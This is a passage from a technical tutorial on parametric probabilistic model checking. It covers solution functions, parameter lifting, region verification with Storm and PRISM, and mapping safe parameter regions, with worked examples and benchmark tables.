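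The fraction-free method can be slower than state elimination. On one version of Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication, it took 342 seconds, while state elimination took 5. It also helps little on chains without loops, where the denominators are trivial and cancelling is quick anyway.

No method can keep the expanded formula small in every case. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a chain that must pass n checks in a row, where check i fails with probability xᵢ. The probability of passing them all is

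(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) ⋯ (1 − xₙ).

For n checks, this formula has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out. With 30 checks, that is more than a billion terms, although the chain has only 32 states.

The time needed to compute a solution function generally grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but polynomially with the number of states and the degree of the transition probabilities. If the probabilities are linear in the parameters, Hutschenreiter and colleagues show that the numerator and denominator each have at most C(n + k, k) terms for n equations and k parameters, where C(n + k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n + k. With 100 equations, the limit is 5,151 terms for two parameters and about 47 trillion for ten. They also found that a 2007 paper by Lanotte and colleagues was wrong to claim that the computation takes polynomial time for any number of parameters, because this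 is true only if that number is fixed.

### Storing a formula without expanding it

The formula has 2ⁿ terms only if a program multiplies the product out. Left as a product, it has n factors, so its size depends heavily on how a tool stores polynomials. A tool can keep them factorised for as long as possible, which makes shared factors easier to find. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) stores probabilities in a similar way in a method for proving regions safe.

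Gainer and colleagues store the formula as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions, multiplications and inverses that stores each repeated expression only once. Adding an operation takes almost no time, and the program never has to cancel common factors. They report speed-ups by a factor of 20 to 120 over storing simplified fractions. The circuits can have millions of nodes, which makes them too large for a person to read, but a computer can evaluate one quickly for any parameter values.

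They also found that circuits often give more accurate results in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The retransmission protocol shows why expanded formulas can be inaccurate. At reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, the largest term of its expanded polynomial is about 215, but the terms cancel to leave an error probability of about 0.00000005. A program that works with 16 significant digits loses nine or ten of them in this cancellation. The unexpanded form, 1 − (1 − (1 − pK·pL)^5)^2, involves no such large numbers. If a tool prints an expanded formula, evaluating it in exact arithmetic is therefore safer.

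### Sizes and times in practice

Jansen and colleagues report two measurements that show how differently states and parameters affect the cost:

| | NAND circuit | win95pts |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | about 300,000 states | 76 random variables |
| Terms in the formula | 4,640 | about 7.5 million |
| Highest degree of a term | 200 | 16 |
| Time | about 90 seconds | about 400 seconds |

The NAND model describes a circuit that stays reliable by using many copies of an unreliable gate. Published versions usually have two parameters, so the formula is compact even though the model has many states. Win95pts is a Bayesian network, a set of random variables whose probabilities depend on one another. It had 200 parameters in this experiment.

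In *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks*, Salmani and Katoen (2021) turn Bayesian networks into parametric Markov chains (pMCs) by assigning values to the variables one at a time. Each state records only the values that later variables still depend on. They used Storm to compute formulas with up to 380 parameters for a large network called hailfinder.

The chain of checks can produce a billion terms from 30 parameters because all the parameters lie on a single path, so every combination of them appears in the formula. In win95pts, by contrast, no term multiplies more than 16 parameters together. The number of parameters is therefore only a rough guide to whether a formula is feasible. It also matters how many of them can occur in the same run of the system.

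Merging equivalent states before computing the formula (bisimulation minimisation) can help more than any choice of algorithm. Equivalent states have matching transitions, so they have the same chance of reaching the target for all parameter values. For one version of Crowds, merging reduced the number of equations from 25,103 to 40, and the fastest solving time fell from 118 seconds to about 0.01 seconds, not counting the time spent merging.

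### Solving a model in pieces

A program can also divide a chain into parts, compute a formula for each and combine the results. Jansen, Corzilius and colleagues (2014), in *Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification*, divide it into strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another. Their algorithm replaces each group with direct transitions from its entrances to its exits. It handles groups inside other groups in the same way, starting with the innermost, and keeps polynomials factorised throughout. They compared it with Hahn and colleagues' tool PARAM and with ordinary state elimination on factorised polynomials, allowing each an hour:

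| Model | PARAM | State elimination, factorised | By component, factorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retransmission protocol, 10,759 states | 3,512 s | 86 s | 147 s |
| Crowds, 37,293 states | 1,978 s | 22 s | 17 s |
| Crowds, 2,888,763 states | no result | no result | 1,031 s |
| NAND, 35,113 states | 78 s | 364 s | 352 s |

Working by component helps most with the Crowds model, which has many nested loops. The NAND model has no loops, and PARAM was faster on this version of it because the other two programs spent time and memory on a large store of factors.

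*Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2021) removes the restriction to strongly connected components. Each fragment has one entrance and may contain several components or only part of one. A longer version, *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022), uses a currency-trading system as an example. The system's model has only 29 states, but 29 parameters affect its probability of success. Each of the system's six operations can call two services. If a service fails, the system retries it with some probability. Otherwise, it tries the other service, or gives up if it has tried both.

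The benefit of dividing the model is easy to see for one operation. Suppose service 1 succeeds with probability p₁ and the system retries it after a failure with probability r₁, and likewise p₂ and r₂ for service 2. Once the system has switched to service 2, it succeeds with probability

b = p₂ / (1 − (1 − p₂)r₂),

so the operation as a whole succeeds with probability

a = (p₁ + (1 − p₁)(1 − r₁)b) / (1 − (1 − p₁)r₁).

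The single symbol a can now replace four parameters in the formula for the whole workflow. Treating all six operations this way reduces the formula from 29 symbols to 11. The resulting system of short formulas is equivalent to the single long one but much quicker to evaluate. According to Jansen and colleagues' survey, experiments with fragments suggest speed-ups of several orders of magnitude.

### Getting a formula from Storm or PRISM

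Storm computes solution functions with its program storm-pars. For the retransmission protocol, the command has the form

`storm-pars --mode solutionfunction --prism model.pm --prop 'P=? [F s=5]'`

The file model.pm contains the protocol, with pK and pL declared as constants that have no value. The property asks for the probability (P=?) that the sender eventually (F) enters state 5, which is the error state. Storm prints a numerator and a denominator. Here the denominator is 1, because the protocol has no loops. Writing r for pK·pL, the numerator is

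1 − 25r² + 100r³ − 200r⁴ + 250r⁵ − 210r⁶ + 120r⁷ − 45r⁸ + 10r⁹ − r¹⁰.

Such a formula is worth checking at a few easy values before use. It gives 1 when r = 0, because no message gets through, and 0 when r = 1, because every message does. Storm's documentation shows this output for version 1.8.2, and the layout may have changed a little by version 1.13.0, released in May 2026.

The equivalent command on the manual page PRISM's *Parametric Model Checking* has the form

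`prism model.pm model.props -param pK=0.1:0.9,pL=0.1:0.9`

The property is now in the file model.props, and each parameter has a lower and an upper bound. Without bounds, PRISM assumes a range from 0 to 1. The manual gives a sample result for a different model with one parameter:

`([0.0,1.0]): { 2 x - 5 | 8 x - 12 }`

The part before the colon is the range in which the formula applies. The vertical bar separates the numerator from the denominator, so the result is (2x − 5) / (8x − 12). The manual's explanation has a misprint, giving the denominator as 8x − 2. PRISM removes states backwards from the target by default, and the option `-paramelimorder` changes the order.

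### When the model has choices

The solution function of an MDP can split into pieces. Suppose, for example, that a sender can use either a single link with reliability y or two links in a row, each with reliability x. The message arrives with probability y in the first case and x² in the second, so the probability under the best policy is max(x², y). This function has two pieces, which meet along the curve y = x².

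Hahn and colleagues compute such functions by turning each choice into an additional parameter that can only be 0 or 1. With v for the sender's choice, the MDP becomes a pMC with the solution function

v · x² + (1 − v) · y.

State elimination works on this pMC as usual, and the maximum over v = 0 and v = 1 gives the result for the MDP. However, every choice adds at least one parameter, and the amount of computation can be exponential in the number of parameters. A model with 20 independent choices between two actions has about a million policies, each of which may have its own formula.

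PRISM reports the result for an MDP as a list of boxes with a formula for each. Boxes cannot fit a curve such as y = x² exactly, so PRISM assigns formulas to boxes only approximately and may leave part of the parameter space undecided, by default up to 5%. Fixing a known policy in the model first avoids both problems, because the resulting pMC has a single formula.

### When to compute a formula

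A formula is most useful when someone needs the probability at many parameter values. Gainer and colleagues evaluated the retransmission protocol with 512 chunks and up to five retransmissions at 361 pairs of reliabilities. PRISM took 571 seconds to solve the model separately for all the pairs, whereas computing the formula once as a circuit and evaluating it at each pair took 3 seconds. For a model of a server that polls eight clients, however, PRISM took 4 seconds to solve the model a similar number of times, and the circuit took 34 seconds. Gainer and colleagues estimate that the circuit would have been as fast as PRISM with two or three times as many values.

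Formulas also suit systems that have to check themselves while running. Fang and colleagues describe computing the formula before deployment, when some parameters are still unknown, and evaluating it later with measured values. Evaluating the formula takes a predictable amount of time, while repeated model checking may not.

The method works best for models with few parameters, or with many that rarely occur together. For these, the formula can show how the parameters trade off, as x ≥ 3/(4 − y) does for the small chain. An engineer who only wants to know whether one box of values is safe may need far less than the formula. Even with the formula, someone still has to show that its value stays within the threshold throughout the box, for example with a solver for polynomial inequalities.

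## Proving that a whole range of values is safe

A solution function gives the probability at any one instantiation, but a safety claim about a region needs a bound that covers infinitely many instantiations. There are two main ways to verify a region. One is to pass the model's equations, or its solution function, to a solver for real arithmetic. The answer is exact, but solvers can rarely handle more than a few parameters. The other is parameter lifting, which turns the parametric model into an ordinary MDP whose worst case is at least as bad as the true one. It works for models with millions of states, but it sometimes fails to prove a guarantee that is true.

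### Asking a solver for a violation

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. Solvers such as Z3, MathSAT and SMT-RAT accept formulas made of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. To verify a region, the analyst negates the guarantee and uses the solver to check whether any instantiation in the region satisfies the negation. If the solver proves that none does, the whole region is safe. Otherwise it returns an instantiation that violates the guarantee, which the analyst can confirm by model checking the resulting Markov chain.

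Junges and colleagues give a small example. A system goes straight to a bad state with probability 1 − p. With probability p it goes to an intermediate state, from which it reaches the bad state with probability q and a permanently safe state otherwise. If x0 and x1 are the probabilities of reaching the bad state from the initial and the intermediate state, a violation of the guarantee "at most 0.4" is a solution of

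x0 = p · x1 + (1 − p), x1 = q, x0 > 0.4

with p and q inside the region. If p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and q between 0.2 and 0.5, the solver finds a solution such as p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, where the probability is 0.65. If p lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and q between 0.1 and 0.2, no solution exists, so the guarantee holds throughout that region.

Such a formula has one unknown for every state and one for every parameter, so it soon becomes too large for a solver. Using the solution function instead removes the state unknowns, which here leaves only 1 − p + p·q > 0.4. But the analyst has to compute the function first, and the solver has to handle a polynomial that may have millions of terms. Jansen and colleagues describe the solver route as exact and complete, meaning it always ends in a correct yes or no if it has enough time, but they add that in practice it does not scale beyond a few parameters.

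### Why the exact question is hard

Better solvers can help with particular models, but a result in complexity theory limits what any solver can do in general. The class ETR, named after the "existential theory of the reals", contains every problem that reduces to asking whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. Feasibility for a pMC is ETR-complete, which means that an analyst can translate any feasibility question into a polynomial question of this kind, as in the example above, and can also translate any such polynomial question into a feasibility question. A fast method for all pMCs would therefore give a fast method for every problem in ETR.

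The second direction is the surprising one, because Markov chains look much more restricted than polynomials. Jansen and colleagues illustrate it with the polynomial y − 2x²y. Suppose someone wants to know whether it can be at least 1/2 for x and y between 0 and 1. The polynomial has a negative coefficient, and a probability cannot be negative, but it can be rewritten as

2(1 − x)·x·y + 2(1 − x)·y + 2(1 − y) + y − 2.

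Adding 2 and dividing by 8 turns the condition into

(2/8)·(1 − x)·x·y + (2/8)·(1 − x)·y + (2/8)·(1 − y) + (1/8)·y ≥ 5/16.

The left side is now the probability of reaching a target in a small chain. The first move selects one of four branches with probabilities 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, or fails with the remaining 1/8. Each branch is a short series of coin flips with biases x and y, and the chain reaches the target only if every flip in the branch comes out as required. The probability of reaching the target is at least 5/16 exactly where the polynomial is at least 1/2.

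ETR contains NP, so a method that solved every case in polynomial time would prove that P equals NP. Region verification is the opposite problem, checking that no violation exists, and *Generalized Parameter Lifting* gives its complexity as co-ETR-complete. The two results do not quite match, because a violation of "at most 0.4" is a probability strictly above 0.4, and for strict inequalities Jansen and colleagues state only that feasibility is NP-hard. NP-hardness is still enough to rule out a general polynomial-time method unless P equals NP.

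The difficulty comes from parameters that occur at several states. If every transition has its own interval, and the values chosen at one state don't restrict those at another, verification takes only polynomial time. Parameter lifting uses this fact by letting a shared parameter take a different value at each state.

### Parameter lifting

Tim Quatmann and colleagues, including Junges, introduced parameter lifting in 2016. Their running example is a chain with two parameters, x and y. From the initial state s0, the system goes to s1 with probability x and to s2 otherwise. From s1, it goes to s2 with probability y and otherwise reaches a target, which represents a bad event in this example. From s2, it goes to s1 with probability y and otherwise reaches a permanently safe state. In the region, x ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 and y from 0.4 to 0.7.

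The value of y that makes the bad event most likely is not obvious. At s1, a low y is worse because it leads straight to the bad event. At s2, a high y is worse because it keeps the system from reaching safety. Parameter lifting avoids this conflict in three steps:

1. Give each state its own copy of the parameter. The y at s1 becomes y1 and the y at s2 becomes y2, and both range from 0.4 to 0.7.
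2. Keep only the two ends of each range. State s0 now has a choice between x = 0.1 and x = 0.8, and s1 and s2 each have a choice between 0.4 and 0.7. The result is an MDP without parameters.
3. Compute the highest probability of the bad event under any policy of this MDP.

For a model this small, the last step is possible by hand. If p1 and p2 are the probabilities of the bad event from s1 and s2, then p1 = y1 · p2 + (1 − y1) and p2 = y2 · p1. Solving these and adding the first move gives

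P(bad) = (x + (1 − x)·y2) · (1 − y1) / (1 − y1·y2).

The best choice at s0 is x = 0.8, because the bad event is always more likely from s1 than from s2. That leaves four combinations:

| y at s1 | y at s2 | P(bad) | Possible in the original chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.629 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.783 | no |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.367 | no |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.553 | yes |

The highest value is 0.94 · 0.6 / 0.72 = 47/60, or about 0.783. Every instantiation in the region corresponds to some setting of the copies, so no instantiation can have a value above 47/60. One run of an ordinary model checker therefore proves the guarantee "at most 0.8" for the whole region.

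The bound is higher than the true maximum because the worst policy uses y = 0.4 at s1 and y = 0.7 at s2, which the original chain does not allow. With y1 = y2 = y, the formula simplifies to

f(x, y) = (x + (1 − x)·y) / (1 + y),

and its maximum in the region is 22/35, or about 0.629, at x = 0.8 and y = 0.4.

When a parameter occurs at only one state, it is safe to keep only the ends of its range, because the worst value cannot lie only in the middle, as it did for the two-coin die. Let a be the probability that the system, starting from that state, reaches the target without returning, and let b be the probability that it returns first and starts again. The overall probability P of reaching the target then satisfies P = a + b·P, so P = a / (1 − b). Both a and b are linear in the parameter, because only the first move depends on it. The derivative of a ratio of two linear functions never changes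 sign, so P either only rises or only falls as the parameter increases, and its highest value lies at one end of the range. Once every state has its own copies of the parameters, this argument applies to each copy in turn.

### Splitting a region to tighten the bound

Suppose the guarantee is "at most 0.7". It holds throughout the region, where the maximum is 0.629, but lifting cannot prove this because its upper bound is 0.783. Lifting also cannot show that the region is unsafe, because the lowest probability in the same MDP is about 0.192. The region's status therefore remains unknown.

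The usual remedy is to split the region and check each part separately. If the split is at y = 0.55, the two copies of y can no longer be 0.4 and 0.7 at the same time:

| Range of y | Worst combination | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.55 | 0.4 at s1, 0.55 at s2 | 0.91 · 0.6 / 0.78 = 0.7 |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | 0.55 at s1, 0.7 at s2 | 0.94 · 0.45 / 0.615 ≈ 0.688 |

Neither bound exceeds 0.7, so the guarantee holds in both parts and therefore in the whole region. The first bound is exactly 0.7, which leaves no room for rounding errors. Splitting at 0.54 is safer in practice because both bounds are then about 0.695.

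As the parts become narrower, the copies can differ less and the bound approaches the true maximum. A threshold closer to that maximum requires more parts. In this example, the range of y must be split into two parts for a threshold of 0.7, four for 0.65 and ten for 0.63.

If the threshold equals the true extreme value, splitting may never succeed. For example, if the sender flips a fair coin to choose between two routes that work with probabilities p and 1 − p, the message arrives with probability exactly 0.5 for every p. But lifting gives each route its own copy of p, so both routes can have their lowest reliability at once. For a range of width w, this gives a lower bound of 0.5 − w/2, which is below 0.5 however narrow the range is.

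### What the theorem proves, and when it applies

Junges and colleagues prove that lifting gives correct answers in the following sense:

- If the guarantee holds under every policy of the lifted MDP, it holds at every instantiation in the region.
- If the guarantee fails under every policy of the lifted MDP, it fails at every instantiation in the region.

If the guarantee holds under some policies and fails under others, the analyst cannot conclude whether the whole region is safe. A policy that violates the guarantee does not refute it, because the policy may combine parameter values that cannot occur together. Refuting the guarantee requires an actual instantiation that violates it, which the analyst may find by testing a few points.

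The theorem has conditions on both the region and the model. The region must be a box that includes its boundary, so that each parameter has a lowest and a highest value that do not depend on the other parameters. The region must also be graph-preserving. This matters because in the chain that fails with probability e at each step, the probability of ever failing jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as e exceeds 0.

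Finally, the chain must be locally monotone, meaning that each transition probability is monotone in each parameter. The solution function need not be monotone. Expressions such as x, 1 − x and x·y are allowed, but x·(1 − x) is not, because it rises and then falls. Junges and colleagues say that most pMCs in the literature meet this condition. A state whose transitions depend on k parameters gets 2ᵏ actions in the MDP, one for each combination of extreme values, so lifting works best if each state uses only a few parameters.

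### How tight and how fast the method is

The MDP has the same states as the original chain, and the program only has to replace the MDP's probabilities when it moves to another region. The time for one region therefore depends mainly on the number of states. In their 2016 experiments, Junges and colleagues divided the parameter space of several models into 625 equal boxes and ran lifting once on each. If lifting gave no answer for a box, they tested its corners. A box with both safe and unsafe corners is mixed, so no method could have proved the whole box safe or unsafe.

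| Model | Parameters | States | Proved safe or unsafe | Mixed | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds protocol | 2 | 104,512 | 95.5% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 44 s |
| NAND circuit | 2 | 35,112 | 89.9% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 21 s |
| Zeroconf protocol (MDP) | 2 | 88,858 | 93.9% | 5.6% | 0.5% | 186 s |
| Consensus protocol (MDP) | 4 | 22,656 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 357 s |
| Vehicle (MDP) | 4 | 379 | 59.4% | 35.4% | 5.3% | 2 s |

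The separate copies could have prevented a proof only in the undecided boxes, which make up at most 5.3% of the total. The relaxation therefore had little effect on these models, at least for boxes of this size.

Lifting can give very loose bounds for large boxes. The x coin of the two-coin die is flipped at the start, in the loop and at the end, and rolling a "two" requires heads the first two times but tails the last. With separate copies of x, the coin can land heads with probability 0.9 at the start and in the loop but 0.1 at the end. For x from 1/10 to 9/10 and y from 3/4 to 5/6, lifting gives an upper bound of about 0.62, although the true maximum is 1/9. The bound for the retransmission protocol, however, is exact, because the protocol's worst case is the same whether parameters are shared or separate.

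Extra parameters can greatly increase the number of regions to check, because halving a box along each of n parameters produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes. Lifting needed 162 regions to classify 95% of the vehicle model's parameter space with two parameters, and 621,175 with four. Jansen and colleagues recommend the method if the model has at most about 15 parameters or if sharing them between states has little effect.

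Solvers did much worse in the 2016 experiments, exceeding the one-hour limit on every benchmark, although the program chose regions in a simple way that often left the solver with hard cases. The solver is still the better choice for some small models. One example from Jansen and colleagues is Herman's protocol, which lets a ring of processes recover from a faulty state by flipping coins. The model has one parameter and 33 states. A solver classified at least 99% of the parameter range within 15 seconds, while lifting reached 64% almost immediately and only about 66% after an hour.

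### When a single corner decides the region

If the probability of the bad event only rises, or only falls, as a parameter increases, the analyst knows which end of that parameter's range is worse. If this is true of every parameter, the worst case is at one corner of the box, and checking one ordinary Markov chain there shows whether the whole region is safe. The result is exact, and the region doesn't need to be split, however many parameters there are.

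This requires a proof that the probability is monotone, because comparing the corners is not enough, as the two-coin die shows. One such proof uses the derivative of the solution function. For the example with s1 and s2, the derivatives of f are

∂f/∂x = (1 − y) / (1 + y) and ∂f/∂y = (1 − 2x) / (1 + y)².

The derivative with respect to x is positive throughout the region, so f is always largest at x = 0.8. The derivative with respect to y changes sign at x = 1/2, so f is not monotone in y over the whole region. At x = 0.8, however, this derivative is negative for every y in the region, so f is largest at y = 0.4. The maximum over the region is therefore 22/35, at the corner x = 0.8, y = 0.4. This is below 0.7, which proves the guarantee "at most 0.7" for the whole region without splitting it.

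For large models, the solution function may not be available. An analyst can then check each state where the parameter occurs. If raising the parameter always moves probability towards a successor from which the bad event is at least as likely, the overall probability cannot fall. This holds for x, which occurs only at s0 and moves probability from s2 to the more dangerous s1. The test is inconclusive for y, because raising y makes the bad event less likely from s1 but more likely from s2. The overall probability may still be monotone in y.

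The simplest case is a parameter that occurs at only one state. The argument about ratios of linear functions shows that the probability being checked is always monotone in this parameter when the others are fixed, though whether it rises or falls may depend on their values.

Monotonicity helps even if it holds for only some parameters. If ten of twelve parameters are monotone in a known direction, the analyst can fix those ten at the worst ends of their ranges and search only the remaining two. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* also cites earlier work that uses monotone parameters to avoid useless splits.

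### When the model also has a choice of actions

For a parametric MDP, lifting adds choices of parameter values to the existing choices of actions. If a safety guarantee has to hold under every policy, both kinds of choice should make the bad event as likely as possible. A single, larger MDP can represent both, and the check works as before.

If the engineer controls the actions, the problem becomes a stochastic game, a two-player version of an MDP. One player chooses actions to keep the bad event unlikely, and the other chooses extreme parameter values to make it likely. Model checkers can solve these games with methods similar to those for MDPs, although the games are harder to solve in theory.

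The game gives one policy that works for every value in the region, which is the stronger guarantee (∃policy ∀v). Proving only the weaker one (∀v ∃policy) may require splitting the region. If the sender with two routes must always use the same route and p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the game gives a success probability of only 0.3. Splitting at p = 0.5 raises this to 0.5 in both halves, enough to guarantee at least 0.5, but the two halves need different routes. An engineer who reads "safe" after such a split therefore needs to know which guarantee the program checked.

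Junges and colleagues presented this method in 2016 as the first for parametric MDPs that was both correct and fast enough to be practical. They compared it with PRISM, which checks a region partly by testing individual points. On eight of the 24 benchmarks, the fastest of PRISM's 30 configurations gave a wrong answer, and seven of those eight were MDPs.

### Merging moves that share a parameter

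Ordinary lifting discards all connections between states, then recovers some of the lost precision by splitting the range into smaller regions. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) adds a step that keeps some of the connections. In its main example, a chain reaches the target through three successive moves, with total probability p·(1 − p)·q. If p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7, the true maximum is 0.175, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7. Ordinary lifting uses a separate copy of p for each move, which raises the bound to 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.294. It therefore has to check at least six regions to prove that the probability is below 0.2.

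The new step, called the big-step transformation, replaces the first two moves with a single move of probability p·(1 − p). This probability is at most 0.25 in the region, so the bound becomes 0.25 · 0.7 = 0.175, and one check is enough.

The transformation can also handle moves on different branches. For the sender that flips a fair coin, it combines the coin flip and the two routes into one move with probability

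0.5·p + 0.5·(1 − p) = 0.5.

The parameter disappears, and a guarantee that no amount of splitting could prove becomes trivial.

Merging every move in the chain would produce the solution function, which gives the tightest possible bound but may be exponentially large. The big-step transformation therefore merges only moves that depend on the same parameter and lie in a part of the chain without loops. It also keeps different parameters in their original order, because changing the order can make the bound worse. In one example with two parameters, one order bounds the probability between 0.33 and 0.55, while the other bounds it between 0.22 and 0.66. For a different region, the first order gives the looser bounds.

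Ordinary lifting cannot use the merged model, because expressions such as p·(1 − p) are not monotone. Generalized lifting instead computes the lowest and highest value of each transition probability in the region and analyses the resulting interval Markov chain. This removes several of the earlier conditions:

- The transition probabilities can be any polynomials.
- The region can include values that remove a transition. For the chain that fails with probability e per step, a range of e from 0 to 0.01 gives bounds of 0 and 1, both of which are correct.
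- The region can include invalid instantiations, where the probabilities leaving a state do not add up to one. The program ignores these.
- Some parameters can be discrete, such as a switch that is either 0 or 1.

The experiments used a version built into Storm, with a limit of one hour per run. To make the guarantees hard to prove, the researchers first searched for the most extreme probability in each region and then set the threshold close to it, just 0.00001 away in the hardest tests. The transformation never increased the number of regions needed. The improvement was largest on a benchmark called nrp, where Storm proved the guarantee for 100 parameters with a single region in under two seconds. Without the transformation, it ran out of time with only five parameters. Other models were often solved ten or a hundred times faster with the transformation, although for some regions of the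 NAND circuit the untransformed model was faster.

The comparison included only instances that at least one of the two versions could solve within the hour, so the results show that the transformation can make a large difference, but not how often both versions fail. The comparison also excluded false guarantees, because a search for counterexamples settles those quickly.

Without the transformation, generalized lifting took 1.46 times as long on average as ordinary lifting on benchmarks that both could handle. But it is much faster when many parameters occur at the same state. For one such family of models, ordinary lifting took 126 seconds with 22 parameters and exceeded 32 gigabytes of memory with 23, because the number of actions doubled with each added parameter. Generalized lifting took less than a second even with 31 parameters.

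Discrete parameters make it possible to verify several designs together. In one test, 16 switches described 65,536 versions of a power controller, each with two uncertain probabilities. Generalized lifting, many of whose checks covered several designs at once, proved the guarantee for all of them in 0.62 seconds. Checking them one at a time took almost 700 seconds.

### Systems that run in continuous time

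The models so far move in discrete time steps. In many reliability models, a component instead fails after a random time, and the failure rate is uncertain. Markov automata describe such systems by waiting for an exponentially distributed time in some states and choosing an action immediately in others. In *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, van de Glind, Volk and Willemse (2026) add parameters to these automata and ask whether the probability of reaching a set of states within a time limit stays on the required side of a threshold.

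Their method divides time into small steps of length δ, which turns the automaton into a parametric MDP, and then applies lifting. A state that the system leaves at rate λ has a probability of 1 − exp(−λδ) of being left within one step. Two difficulties arise. Lifting cannot handle the exponential function, so the program replaces it with two polynomials, one slightly too high and one slightly too low. The discrete model also ignores the possibility of two timed moves within one step. If t is the time limit and λ is now the highest rate in the model, the resulting error is at most

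1 − exp(−λt) · (1 + λδ)^(t/δ),

which is roughly λ²·δ·t/2 for small δ.

Unlike the error from lifting, this error does not vanish as the region shrinks. If it prevents an answer, splitting the region does not help, and the program has to shorten the time steps. By the approximation above, reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many steps, and doubling the highest rate takes four times as many. The measured times fit this pattern. For a model with 187 states and rates of up to 10, checking one region took 3.4 seconds with an error limit of 0.001 and 32.3 seconds with a limit of 0.0001. With the limit at 0.001, raising the highest rate to 20 increased the time to 12.4 seconds.

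van de Glind and colleagues report a definite answer for every region they checked, usually within a second. However, whenever they asked whether a guarantee held for all values in one of these regions, the answer was no, and a single counterexample is enough for that. The times therefore say little about how long it takes to prove a region safe. Separate experiments, in which the program divided each region into smaller parts, did produce proofs of safety, but most of these runs reached the 15-minute limit with part of the region still undecided.

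For models without a choice of actions, the older tool PRISM-PSY is much faster and does not divide time into steps. It classified 99.9% of the region for a manufacturing model in 67 seconds, whereas the new method had classified 73.4% after 15 minutes. But PRISM-PSY cannot handle Markov automata, and it requires every uncertain rate to be a constant multiple of a single parameter.

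## Mapping the safe values and finding the nearest failure

Region verification gives one answer per box. If the box contains both safe and unsafe values, the engineer learns only that the guarantee fails somewhere inside. One way to locate the failures is to divide the whole parameter space into boxes that are safe, unsafe or still unknown. Another is to start from the nominal values and look for the margin, which is the size of the smallest change that breaks the guarantee.

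### How a program builds the map

The simplest procedure tries to prove the whole region safe, then tries to prove it unsafe. If both attempts fail, it splits the region into equal parts and repeats. This wastes a lot of work. Junges and colleagues describe what happens for the two-coin die: the full parameter space is mixed and so are its four quarters, so the first ten checks decide nothing. They recommend a loop that uses cheap tests of individual points to choose the boxes:

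1. Check the guarantee at a few points, either by ordinary model checking or by evaluating the solution function. Add further points between safe and unsafe ones to locate the boundary roughly.
2. Propose a box in which all the tested points agree, and guess that the whole box is safe (or unsafe).
3. Try to prove the guess, with parameter lifting or a solver. If the proof succeeds, add the box to the map. If a solver finds a counterexample, add it to the tested points.
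4. Split whatever remains undecided, and take the largest boxes first.
5. Stop when the safe and unsafe boxes together cover a chosen share of the volume, such as 95%.

The user can stop the loop at any time, because every box already on the map has been proved correct. The loop rarely finishes, because a finite number of boxes cannot fit a curved boundary exactly.

Programs differ mainly in how they choose boxes. Halving gives small boxes with simple bounds, but it doesn't account for where the boundary lies. A program can instead start from a corner of the region and grow the largest box that contains no contradicting point. This covers a lot of volume quickly if the proofs succeed, but lifting is least precise and solvers are slowest on large boxes.

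*PROPhESY*, by Dehnert, Junges and colleagues, describes a tool that used an early version of the loop. The tool always computed the solution function first and used a solver for every proof. For many benchmarks, it could decide more than 90% of the parameter space within a minute. Users could draw regions as convex polygons. The later version uses only boxes, partly because solvers verify them faster and partly because lifting requires them.

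### How much of the space a program can decide

Junges and colleagues ran the loop for up to an hour on each of several models. They tried lifting and two ways of using a solver, one with the model's equations and one with its solution function. The table gives the share of the parameter space that each approach decided, with the better of the two solver results:

| Model | Parameters | States | Lifting | Solver |
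|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman's protocol, 5 processes | 1 | 33 | 66% | 99% |
| NAND circuit, small | 2 | 178 | 99% | 98% |
| NAND circuit, large | 2 | 1,697,732 | 99% | 0% |
| Retransmission protocol (MDP) | 2 | 40,721 | 87% | 0% |
| Network scheduling | 8 | 52 | 12% | 32% |

Herman's protocol is the case described earlier, in which lifting soon stalls and a solver finishes within seconds. This is probably because one parameter, the probability of passing on a token, governs the moves of every process, so lifting loses a lot of precision by giving each state its own copy. But even for this protocol, the solver is not always better. With seven processes, the solver proved within a minute that the range from 0.28 to 0.35 violates the requirement, and lifting could not. For the range from 0.80 to 0.90, lifting found a proof in a hundredth of a second, while the solver found none in two minutes.

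For the small NAND circuit, lifting decided 98% of the space in half a second, while the faster solver method took almost six minutes. The difficulty also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the boundary lies in one corner of the space, so a few large boxes cover nearly everything. A threshold of 0.3 moves the boundary inwards and requires more boxes, though lifting is still fastest.

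The network scheduling model has only 52 states, yet no method decided even a third of its parameter space. Some other models with eight parameters are easier. Jansen and colleagues report that a program covered 80–90% of the space for three such Bayesian networks in roughly 100 to 1,000 seconds.

### Reading Storm's map of the retransmission protocol

Storm draws the map as text if the model has two parameters. Its documentation includes a map of the retransmission protocol for reliabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The guarantee is P(error) ≤ 0.99, which is far too weak to be useful but makes a simple illustration. The command resembles the one for a solution function, but it sets the mode to `partitioning`, includes the threshold in the property and gives the bounds for pK and pL in the option `--region`. In the resulting map, 95.3125% of the region is safe, 0% is unsafe and 4.6875% is unknown.

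These figures follow from repeatedly dividing a square into four:

1. Of the four quarters of the region, three are safe. The fourth, where both reliabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.5, remains undecided.
2. Dividing that quarter again gives three more safe squares. Now 93.75% of the area is safe, and only the square from 0.1 to 0.3 is left.
3. Dividing this square gives one safe part, from 0.2 to 0.3 in both directions. That brings the total to 95.3125%, which is above the default target of 95%, so the program stops.

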